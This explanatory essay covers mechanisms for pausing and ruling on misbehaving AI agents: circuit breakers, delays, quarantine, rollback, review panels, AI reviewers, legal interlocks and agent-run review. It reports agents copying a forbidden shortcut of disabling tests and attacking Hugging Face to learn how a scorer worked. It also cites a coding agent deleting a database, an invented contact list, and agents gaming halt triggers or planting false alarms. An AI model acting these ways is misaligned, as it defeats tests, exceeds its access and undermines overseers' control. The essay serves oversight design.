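A journal's version of a hold is the expression of concern, a warning attached to a suspect paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics recommends that editors consider one when the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation will take a long time. *The Lancet* published one about the Surgisphere paper a day or two before retracting it.

An editor can withdraw the notice if the paper turns out to be sound, so it makes sense to publish one on weaker evidence than a retraction needs. A wrong notice still hurts the authors, because colleagues may remember the suspicion longer than they remember the withdrawal.

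Readers can still use and cite a paper that carries the notice, however. Hsiao and Schneider found that few later citations acknowledge even a full retraction. For agents, the equivalent would be a label on a suspect entry in the shared record. Most of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat despite a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, so labeling an entry as under audit might deter even fewer.

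### A week to object

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central owner. Ethereum, one of the largest, is slow and expensive to use directly, so separate networks such as Arbitrum and Optimism process transactions and post the results to it. Ethereum treats a posted result as provisional for about a week and discards it if someone proves it wrong in that time. Otherwise the result becomes final.

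Users hardly notice the wait for most purposes. Someone who receives money on one of these networks can spend it there within seconds, but can't move it to Ethereum until the week is over. The delay therefore applies to the step that nobody could reverse. Firms will check the transactions themselves and advance the money for a fee, so that step can be quick for someone who pays.

Nobody has to review an uncontested result, and a single honest objector is enough to stop a false one. The week-long waiting period gives that objector time to notice the error and to get the proof onto Ethereum even if others try to keep it out. But this works only if people can object. For more than two years before June 2024, Optimism imposed the waiting period without a working system for proving errors, so the wait gave users little protection.

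Disputes over agents' actions are harder to settle than blockchain disputes, which can be resolved by repeating the calculation. No calculation shows whether an agent has begun to pursue something its users didn't intend, so a challenge to an agent's action would still need a reviewer. The challenge window would have to be long enough for the review, or the action would have to stay on hold until the review ended.

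### Circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea of a market halt to AI agents. It describes a controlled market in which agents would sell services to one another. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly made tools.

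The market would respond in tiers. At first it would charge certain fast-moving agents more per transaction or limit how often they could send requests. At the extreme, it would pause all non-essential activity. Any halt would trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

The injunction rule supports having tiers of holds, because a cheaper hold requires less certainty. Suppose the company in the example could stop the spread by making its shared record read-only for six hours, which would slow the agents and cost $6,000. With a doubling time of two hours, this hold is worthwhile at 18% certainty, while a full halt requires 69%. The read-only hold helps only if the record is the sole channel between the agents.

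Most of these warning signs measure speed or concentration, so they might miss a deviation that spreads through ordinary messages at an ordinary rate. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving notes in a shared system for weeks before their message traffic brought it down.

### Delays between decision and action

Reid and colleagues recommend similar breakers for markets and resources that agents from several organisations share. They also propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect. Their example is a market for insurance or energy in which thousands of shopping agents notice a small price cut and switch to the same seller. The seller raises its price, the agents all move to another seller, and the cycle repeats. A delay gives sellers, regulators and other agents time to react and reduces the swings.

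A delay would also slow the spread of a deviation. In Vaid's networks, the number of cheating agents doubled about every two rounds. If each agent's work became visible to the others only after an hour, a round would take at least an hour, and the number of cheaters would take at least two hours to double. A gradual correction, which has to take effect within about 1.44 doubling times, would then have nearly three hours. Warnings would have to be exempt from the delay, though, because in the same experiments they cut cheating sharply only when they came early.

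Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period before deals between organisations take effect, during which a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) can still cancel. In their example, a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes the deal at too high a price.

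Applying such pauses to everything would remove most of the benefit of using agents. *Relic* (2026), a study of software for running organisations of agents, describes trial sessions in which useful work continued while the human was still thinking. Sometimes another agent with enough authority settled a pending question before the human answered. Clearer displays helped people understand the situation faster, but they were still slower than the agents. The study concludes that if every consequential decision waited for a person, the system would be a workflow that repeatedly stops for its operator.

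### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantine stops only the affected agents. Tomašev and colleagues would impose it automatically when monitoring finds, for example, that an agent is creating new agents unusually fast. The main difficulty is that an agent may have delegated parts of its work to others, which continue after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task. Reid and colleagues suggest that stopping a supervising agent should also stop the agents it started, and that every agent should have a time limit in case the stop signal never arrives.

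Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, which for a single agent may mean restoring some files. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of ways to separate agents from one another, warns that rollback becomes much harder once agents share memory and pass information through a network.

Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a project in which agents have their own computers and a shared group chat. In mid-2025 one agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was none. To undo this, someone would have had to delete the file and every note that relied on it. That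 requires a log of who wrote each entry and who read it.

Nearly all of these measures are still untested. Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues recommend breakers, delays and clearance periods but report no trials of them. Experiments have tested guards that limit the spread of bad content between agents. *INFA-Guard* (2026) tried one on groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, and measured how many agents misbehaved and whether the majority still succeeded. The researchers introduced the bad content through prompts, tools and memory, so the test concerns deliberate attacks more than deviations that agents start on their own.

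The closest thing to a real trial of rollback came in July 2026, when OpenAI replaced its shared software store. The replacement removed what the agents had written but did not change their tendency to write it.

### China's breaker of January 2016

The best-known failure of a trading halt is the circuit breaker that China introduced at the start of 2016, which lasted four trading days. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?* lists both triggers. The market hit both on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January the breaker closed the market within half an hour of its opening, and the regulator withdrew the scheme that evening.

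The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt approaching sell early to avoid being trapped, and so trigger it. The narrow gap between the triggers made this worse, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another fall of two percentage points would close the market. The first two US triggers are six points apart.

Agents that knew what triggers a halt might rush to finish something before the halt came, or stay just below the threshold. Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both recommend hiding how monitoring works from the agents. But secrecy can also give agents a reason to attack, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test's scorer worked. It is better to make the trigger safe for agents to know, for instance by setting it well below the level at which damage begins and starting with a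 mild hold.

### Holds that become verdicts

Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. American Hospital Supply had posted a $5 million bond to cover any damage from the injunction if it proved wrong, but Posner acknowledged that the money might come too late to save the company. He was sceptical that the injunction had caused the bankruptcy, since Hospital Products had never asked the trial judge to lift it. Even so, if the company had gone out of business before the trial ended, winning would have done little for it.

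Haste also weakens the checks on the first decision. Posner wrote that a judge ruling on an injunction can't give reasons as full as a final decision would need, and that an appeal court should overturn the ruling only if it is strongly convinced that the judge went beyond reasonable bounds.

US courts partly solve this by setting an expiry date on their most hurried orders. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days. A hold on agents could also lapse unless a named person renews it and gives reasons. But the time limit has to leave enough time to find the cause, which OpenAI had not done when it restarted its tests in July.

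Tomašev and colleagues also call for safe ways to resume work when a halt proves unwarranted. If restarting a group of agents loses days of work, the people in charge may hesitate to stop it.

### Alarms that someone provokes

At a 6% threshold, one convincing piece of false evidence could stop 1,000 agents. A competitor might plant it, or an agent might use it to halt agents that would have exposed its conduct. Exchanges face less of this risk because an investor who wants to push a whole market down by 7% has to risk a lot of money.

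The injunction bond deals with the problem by making the party that asked for the order pay if the order was wrong. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose a deposit from the agent doing high-risk work, which pledges assets beforehand and loses them if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Requiring a deposit from whoever raises an alarm would discourage false reports but also honest ones, which are already rare among agents. Mild first steps are probably the better defence, since an attacker gains little by making a shared record read-only for an hour.

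Frequent false alarms also tire reviewers. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest mixing known failures in with the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### What a hold cannot undo or see

A hold or delay protects against an irreversible act only if it comes before the act. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. Reid and colleagues give examples that cross organisational boundaries, in which a counterparty has already shipped the goods or an agent has passed on confidential data. Operators would therefore have to sort actions in advance, letting reversible ones run at once and delaying the others, much as blockchain users can spend money immediately but have to wait to withdraw it.

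Reversible steps can be hard to tell from irreversible ones. An operator can delete a message, but an agent that has read it may keep acting on it for as long as the conversation lasts. Reading a message is therefore closer to irreversible than writing one.

Every hold also depends on someone noticing the problem. Market halts respond to public prices that change by the second, but value deviations have no such measure. OpenAI had its first sign of a problem 40 days before it acted. A built-in delay starts without anyone detecting a problem, but it helps only if someone examines the pending actions before it ends.

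Reviewers can catch some deviations by checking pending actions at random. If they examine one in ten and recognise any deviation they see, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 deviant actions, because the chance of missing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A spreading deviation produces many deviant actions, so random checks would probably find it early. A single harmful action would still have a 90% chance of getting through.

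## Making the final decision faster

A hold gives reviewers more time, but someone still has to decide the case, and a hold that lasts for months does damage of its own. Reformers have tried to speed up the decision by cutting waiting time, giving review work to AI, writing rules in advance for software to enforce, and proposing institutions that agents run themselves.

### Panels, triage and deadlines

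Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Facebook (2020) originally expected the Board to decide a case and the company to act on the ruling in about 90 days. The original plan also let the company send urgent cases straight to the Board. In February 2023 the Board announced a faster track on which it could rule within 48 hours of accepting a case and would take at most 30 days, according to Reuters' *Meta Oversight Board to begin reviewing cases more quickly* (2023).

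The Board saves time on these cases partly by gathering less evidence and partly by involving fewer people. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*, a panel decides them instead of all 23 members, and the Board takes no public comments. The panel still deliberates and publishes a written decision, according to the announcement quoted by Social Media Today. Outsiders therefore cannot correct a mistake about, for example, the local meaning of a phrase before the decision, but they can still read the reasons afterwards.

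The Board first used this track in December 2023, for two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. It announced the cases on 7 December and ruled on 19 December. Meta had already restored both posts behind a warning screen. Such reversals are common enough to have their own category, the summary decision. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines this as a decision on a post where Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected the case. In these cases, Meta corrects the error because a review is coming, before the review takes place.

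The Board can be quick partly because it hears very few cases. It published 35 decisions between its creation in late 2020 and February 2023, fewer than two a month. Facebook intended the caseload to be small and expected the Board to choose the cases most likely to guide later decisions. Choosing cases this way helps people with similar complaints in future, but most users who appeal never get a ruling from the Board.

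A standing panel also saves time spent finding reviewers and agreeing on terms. Its independence still depends on who can send it cases. Meta refers urgent cases to the Oversight Board, whose co-chairs accept or reject them, although the Board may also expedite users' appeals. An AI company with the same arrangement could refer only the deviations it was willing to discuss. Letting employees, customers or an outside monitor refer cases would fix this without adding delay.

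The European Union uses deadlines and competition between reviewers. Under its Digital Services Act, a user who disagrees with a platform's decision can go to any dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body has 90 days to rule, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. It must be independent of platforms and users, and its pay can't depend on the result. But users choose the body and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business. The rulings also don't bind the platform.

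One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, issued more than 1,500 decisions in about its first ten months. Over three-quarters went against the platform, partly because the centre ruled by default when a platform failed to send it the disputed post. A panel reviewing agents could likewise keep them stopped if their operator does not hand over the logs by a deadline. As with the Surgisphere retraction, a default ruling saves time but leaves the underlying question unresolved.

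These tracks publish how long they take, but it is unclear from those times whether quick rulings are as accurate as slow ones. The tracks are also still slow compared with agents. A gradual correction that takes 48 hours can contain a deviation only if the deviation takes at least 33 hours to double.

### Giving review work to AI

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both sides have to agree to use it. The software, developed using more than 1,500 past awards, sorts the claims and evidence, shows each side a summary of its case to check, and drafts a reasoned award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

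This shortens the reading and writing, and both sides can still reply by correcting the summary. The association forecast savings in time and cost, but that is weak evidence because the association is the seller. Accuracy is harder to measure because arbitration is usually private and courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, so few wrong awards are discovered.

The human arbitrator is also less independent of the software than two separate arbitrators would be of each other, because the arbitrator starts from a draft that already has a conclusion. To measure the effect, the association could ask arbitrators to decide a random sample of cases before seeing the draft, and count how often their decisions differ from it.

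AI can also look for errors that nobody has reported. In late 2024, a widely covered study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen tools turned out to contain a multiplication error, giving 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The error inspired the Black Spatula Project, in which volunteers use language models to find such mistakes. A similar project, YesNoError, screened more than 37,000 papers in about two months. Nick Brown, a specialist in research integrity, checked 40 of the papers it had flagged and found that 14 of the flags were wrong.

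A team at Stanford University got better results by restricting its GPT-5-based checker to mistakes with a definite answer, such as errors in formulas and tables. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported in AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%), most of which were minor.

Screening speeds up detection. It needs no permission from the journal, so it can be highly independent of the institution. However, the reports go to journal editors, who are already slow to decide complaints, and screening could lengthen their backlog.

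Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers have a serious flaw, and a checker flags 80 of them along with 10% of the sound papers. Editors receive 1,070 reports, and only 7.5% of them concern a serious flaw. The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that reads agents' transcripts, since most transcripts are harmless. The institution needs a quick second check, such as running the disputed code again, before a person reviews a report.

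Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs propose notes, while people continue to do the rating. Drafting can therefore take seconds, but a note still has to wait for enough people to rate it. Because the raters are a varied group of people, their judgements are more statistically independent than those of an AI panel would be.

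A platform might save time by asking for fewer ratings. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 Community Notes and found that a plain majority vote matched the system's verdict 99.1% of the time, and 98.0% of the time for notes with only 5 to 15 ratings. But the sample included only notes with a settled verdict, so it left out those on which raters never agreed. The notes with few ratings may also have been easier to judge. The replay measured agreement with Community Notes rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how reliable AI-written notes are.

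### Rules settled in advance

People can also decide on rules before any case arises and let software apply them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) proposes putting the rules for a group of agents in a public file called the manifest. Each rule specifies whom it covers, what they must or must not do, when it applies and what happens if they break it. One program compares the agents' logged actions and messages with the manifest, and another imposes the penalties.

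The penalties form a "governance graph", a map of the statuses an agent can have and how it can move between them. In one version, an agent starts as active, and successive violations move it to warned, then fined, then suspended. Good conduct can move it back.

Pierucci and colleagues want to make rule-breaking unprofitable, so the penalty S has to exceed the gain Δu from breaking the rule. A penalty just above Δu is enough only if the monitor catches every violation. If it catches a share q of them, the expected penalty is q × S, and S must exceed Δu / q. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, a shortcut worth 10 points to an agent needs a penalty above 100 points.

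The same group tested the idea on agents that competed in a simulated market and could profit by colluding. According to their companion paper, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to about 6% under the governance graph, while a written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Every agent in the market had a profit that a fine could reduce, but it is less clear that a fine would deter an agent that copies a shortcut to finish its task. Johnson adds that many agents don't remember earlier sanctions, so a sanction has to work by limiting what the agent can do.

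Graduated penalties also work better against repeat offenders than against contagion. Each agent moves through the graph separately, so when a deviation spreads to 1,000 agents, nearly all are first offenders and receive only a warning. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that some areas, such as content moderation, may need a single quick sanction because a gradual response would allow irreversible harm. A deviation that agents copy from one another probably belongs in that group.

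They also argue that checking rules is easier than checking agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent behaves well alone. The rules need checking only once regardless of the number of agents, though the work of monitoring still grows with that number. Checking rules helps only if the monitor covers every channel the agents use, including improvised ones such as the software store at OpenAI.

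Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a "legal interlock", software attached to each agent that checks its consequential acts against contracts and other legal instruments before the acts take effect. These instruments are written partly as code and partly as ordinary legal text. The interlock can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to another control system that has authority over the act.

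For example, when a bank's agent makes payments for a client, the interlock compares each one with the agent's limit, the client's instruction and the contract with the receiving bank. If the amount is above the limit, the interlock holds the money until it receives a further verdict. If the client withdraws the instruction, the agent's authority to pay ends at once.

Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". They compare the responsible person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares and is fairly answerable for the resulting trades. Decisions take almost no time in cases the clauses cover. The people responsible for the agent have early notice because they agreed to the clauses, and the record shows which version of which clause produced each verdict. But an operator cannot reply before a denial. An operator who thinks a clause is wrong has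 to get it changed and remains subject to it in the meantime.

How independent the verdicts are depends on who drafts the clauses, so a company that writes all the clauses for its own agents is still judging itself. For dealings between organisations, Blycha and colleagues propose that each side run its own interlock and that certain acts need approval from both. Simple coded clauses avoid the blind spots that AI reviewers share, but if a clause is drafted wrongly, every interlock repeats the mistake in every case.

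### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park also covers bicycles and toy cars. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of cars and may never have considered the other two. The same problem arises with software when an agent does something that the drafters of the rules never imagined.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a matter the clauses omit is "left unconstrained by them". They use Kolt's example of an agent that has to run an online business profitably and does so by dubious means. Neither a spending cap nor a list of approved trading partners would stop the agent from setting prices that mislead customers.

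They suggest several ways to catch such cases. The instrument can contain a broad standard, such as a ban on misleading customers, which an AI evaluator applies to each act. It can also refer whole classes of acts to a person. Software can detect departures from an agent's normal pattern and narrow the agent's permissions before it breaks any clause. Auditors, the responsible person or a court handle any remaining cases afterwards, which takes as long as any other case.

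An AI evaluator brings back the shared errors that coded clauses avoid, while cases sent to a person must wait in a queue again. Blycha and colleagues would limit how often a group of agents may escalate. Above that rate, the interlock would narrow what the agents can do until the responsible person has caught up. They would also train a model on the person's past decisions. The model could deny an act or ask for further approval, but only the person could widen an agent's authority.

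Chai (2026) accepts the same limit in *Alignment as Institutional Design*. He argues for building rules into the structure of a single AI system, so that its parts do better by behaving well than by behaving badly. He compares this to a city where property rights and traffic conventions settle most matters without the police. But he says the police are still needed for new situations, and that good design can at most make misbehaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

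Settling rules in advance therefore saves no time on the first case of an unforeseen kind, but it saves a great deal on later ones. Once a person has ruled, a new clause can apply to every agent at once, whereas a journal's retraction reaches only the readers who notice it.

Blycha and colleagues present a design for the interlock and plan to simulate it, but they have not tested it. The closest evidence they cite is the Flinders Harness, a layer of fixed rules around a language model that gives advice for public bodies. Its developers graded about 12,600 answers from four leading models, and all four scored higher with the harness. Much of the gain came from requiring citations and approved sources.

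An earlier version of the Flinders Harness narrowed the gap in refusal rates between the most and least cautious of ten models from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. This result is less certain because language models wrote and checked the test questions. The developers also limit their recommendations to single answers, excluding agents.

### An institution run by agents

Johnson's protocol would let agents decide what goes into a knowledge base that they share. It would work as follows:

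1. An agent submits an entry, and agents that follow the topic receive a notice.
2. The entry becomes accepted if nobody objects within a set time, for example three hours, or six for a sensitive topic. An objector has to give a reason.
3. If someone objects, reviewers may discuss the entry for a limited time. They then vote without seeing one another's votes, and votes from agents with better records count for more.
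4. If the vote is unclear, an arbiter decides the case by asking whether the discussion was fair. If someone contests that ruling too, human administrators take over.
5. A trusted agent can later dispute an accepted entry. New reviewers hear the dispute, and removing the entry takes a stronger majority than accepting it did.
6. Any agent can report content that is illegal or immediately harmful. A designated reviewer can hide it at once, and the ordinary dispute procedure then decides whether to restore it.

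Nearly all the time saved is waiting time. Uncontested entries need no reviewer, and a time limit on every stage keeps cases from waiting indefinitely. Deliberation happens only when someone objects, so the protocol depends on agents speaking up. But no agent tried to alert a person in the OpenAI transcripts that investigators searched.

Hiding the votes partly protects their statistical independence, but Johnson does not require reviewers to run on different models and acknowledges that copies of one model would share its blind spots. The reputation system could make this worse. An agent's standing rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it doesn't, so if most reviewers share a mistake, the few that see it lose influence. The protocol partly compensates by heavily penalising agents that approved an entry that others later remove. Johnson concedes that the argument for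 the reputation system is circular, because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

He tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents, which were short programs with fixed behavior, not language models. Some voted honestly, some approved everything, and some copied the most respected voter. With a moderate number of bad agents, 82.6% of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. With many bad agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%, so the protocol still accepted about one poor entry for every four good ones.

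Hiding the votes mattered most, since the share of good entries fell by more than eight percentage points without it. But Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to copy others, so hiding votes was bound to help, and the size of the benefit depends on how common copying is among real agents. Discussion before the vote made no measurable difference, though the simulation modeled it only as a boost to participants' accuracy. The simulation left out the three-hour fast track and the arbitration stage and never triggered the sanctions, so the steps that would save the most time are still untested.

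Törnberg works at a more general level and proposes seven principles for institutions of agents:

- Those who benefit from the institution contribute to it.
- Those with authority have to answer for it, and others can appeal.
- Different bodies handle tasks that call for different judgements.
- Reviewers differ and judge separately.
- Criticism leads to correction.
- People set the goals.
- The institution tests its own rules and revises them.

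The principle on contributions addresses delay most directly. In human science, writing a paper takes long enough that reviewers can more or less keep up. Agents can write papers much faster, so Törnberg would require operators to earn credits by reviewing and spend them when their agents submit work. The supply of reviews would then grow with the number of papers. He warns that operators may earn credits through shallow reviews or collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews, which takes back some of the time saved.

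Deciding questions separately would also save time. A journal that judges only whether a finding is sound can leave readers and search tools to judge its importance. Similarly, a panel reviewing a deviation could decide quickly whether agents broke a rule, and take longer over who was responsible and whether the rule was a good one.

Törnberg's MoltJournal puts five of the seven principles into practice, covering contributions, authority, separate tasks, varied reviewers and correction. Its rules are in a file that programs can read, and it logs every decision publicly. The people or organisations behind the agents bear responsibility, since an agent can be copied or replaced. Törnberg reports no results yet. He proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules. These could also measure how long agents take to correct a planted error under each set of rules.

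### One forbidden shortcut

Suppose 1,000 coding agents share a record. One of them discovers that it can switch off a failing test and submit broken code, which the operator forbids. At first, the number of agents doing this doubles every hour. With logistic growth, the four remedies would compare roughly as follows:

| Remedy | When a ruling could come | Agents using the shortcut by then |
|---|---|---|
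| Standing panel on an expedited track | 48 hours | All 1,000 |
| AI reviewer, with a person confirming after 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 |
| AI reviewer, with a person confirming the next morning | 10 hours | About 500 |
| Interlock with a clause against changing tests | Before the first use | None |
| Interlock without such a clause | Only after someone notices | Possibly all 1,000 |
| Agent-run review, if nobody objects | 3 hours, as an approval | 8 |

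The panel acts too late to prevent anything unless someone has already stopped the agents. But it is best placed to decide whether the operator's broken tests were partly to blame, because it has time to hear the people involved and, if properly set up, has no stake in the answer.

The AI reviewer's result depends almost entirely on the person who must confirm its finding. An operator could let the reviewer pause the shared record on its own while leaving the verdict to that person. The reviewer might also excuse the shortcut, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agents.

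The interlock works best against shortcuts its drafters anticipated. A clause against changing tests, for example, doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The drafters could also require code to solve the actual problem, but then an AI reviewer or a person has to judge whether it does. Even a denied attempt can spread if other agents can read it, since agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

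In the agent-run institution, an agent might submit the shortcut as a helpful tip. Reviewers can see the entry while it is pending, and if they can also use it, the waiting period doesn't slow the spread. If no one objects within three hours, the tip is accepted, and agents copy accepted examples more readily than any others. If an agent does object in time, the result depends on when the vote takes place, because agents who already use the shortcut have a habit to defend. Eight agents are in that position after three hours, and about half the voters are after ten. The operator would therefore need reviewers from outside the group, which Johnson's protocol doesn't require.

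Whichever procedure decides the case, the operator could then add a clause that stops the shortcut for all 1,000 agents at once. But the code the agents had already submitted with the tests switched off would still be in use, and someone would have to find it, test it and repair whatever other agents had built on it.
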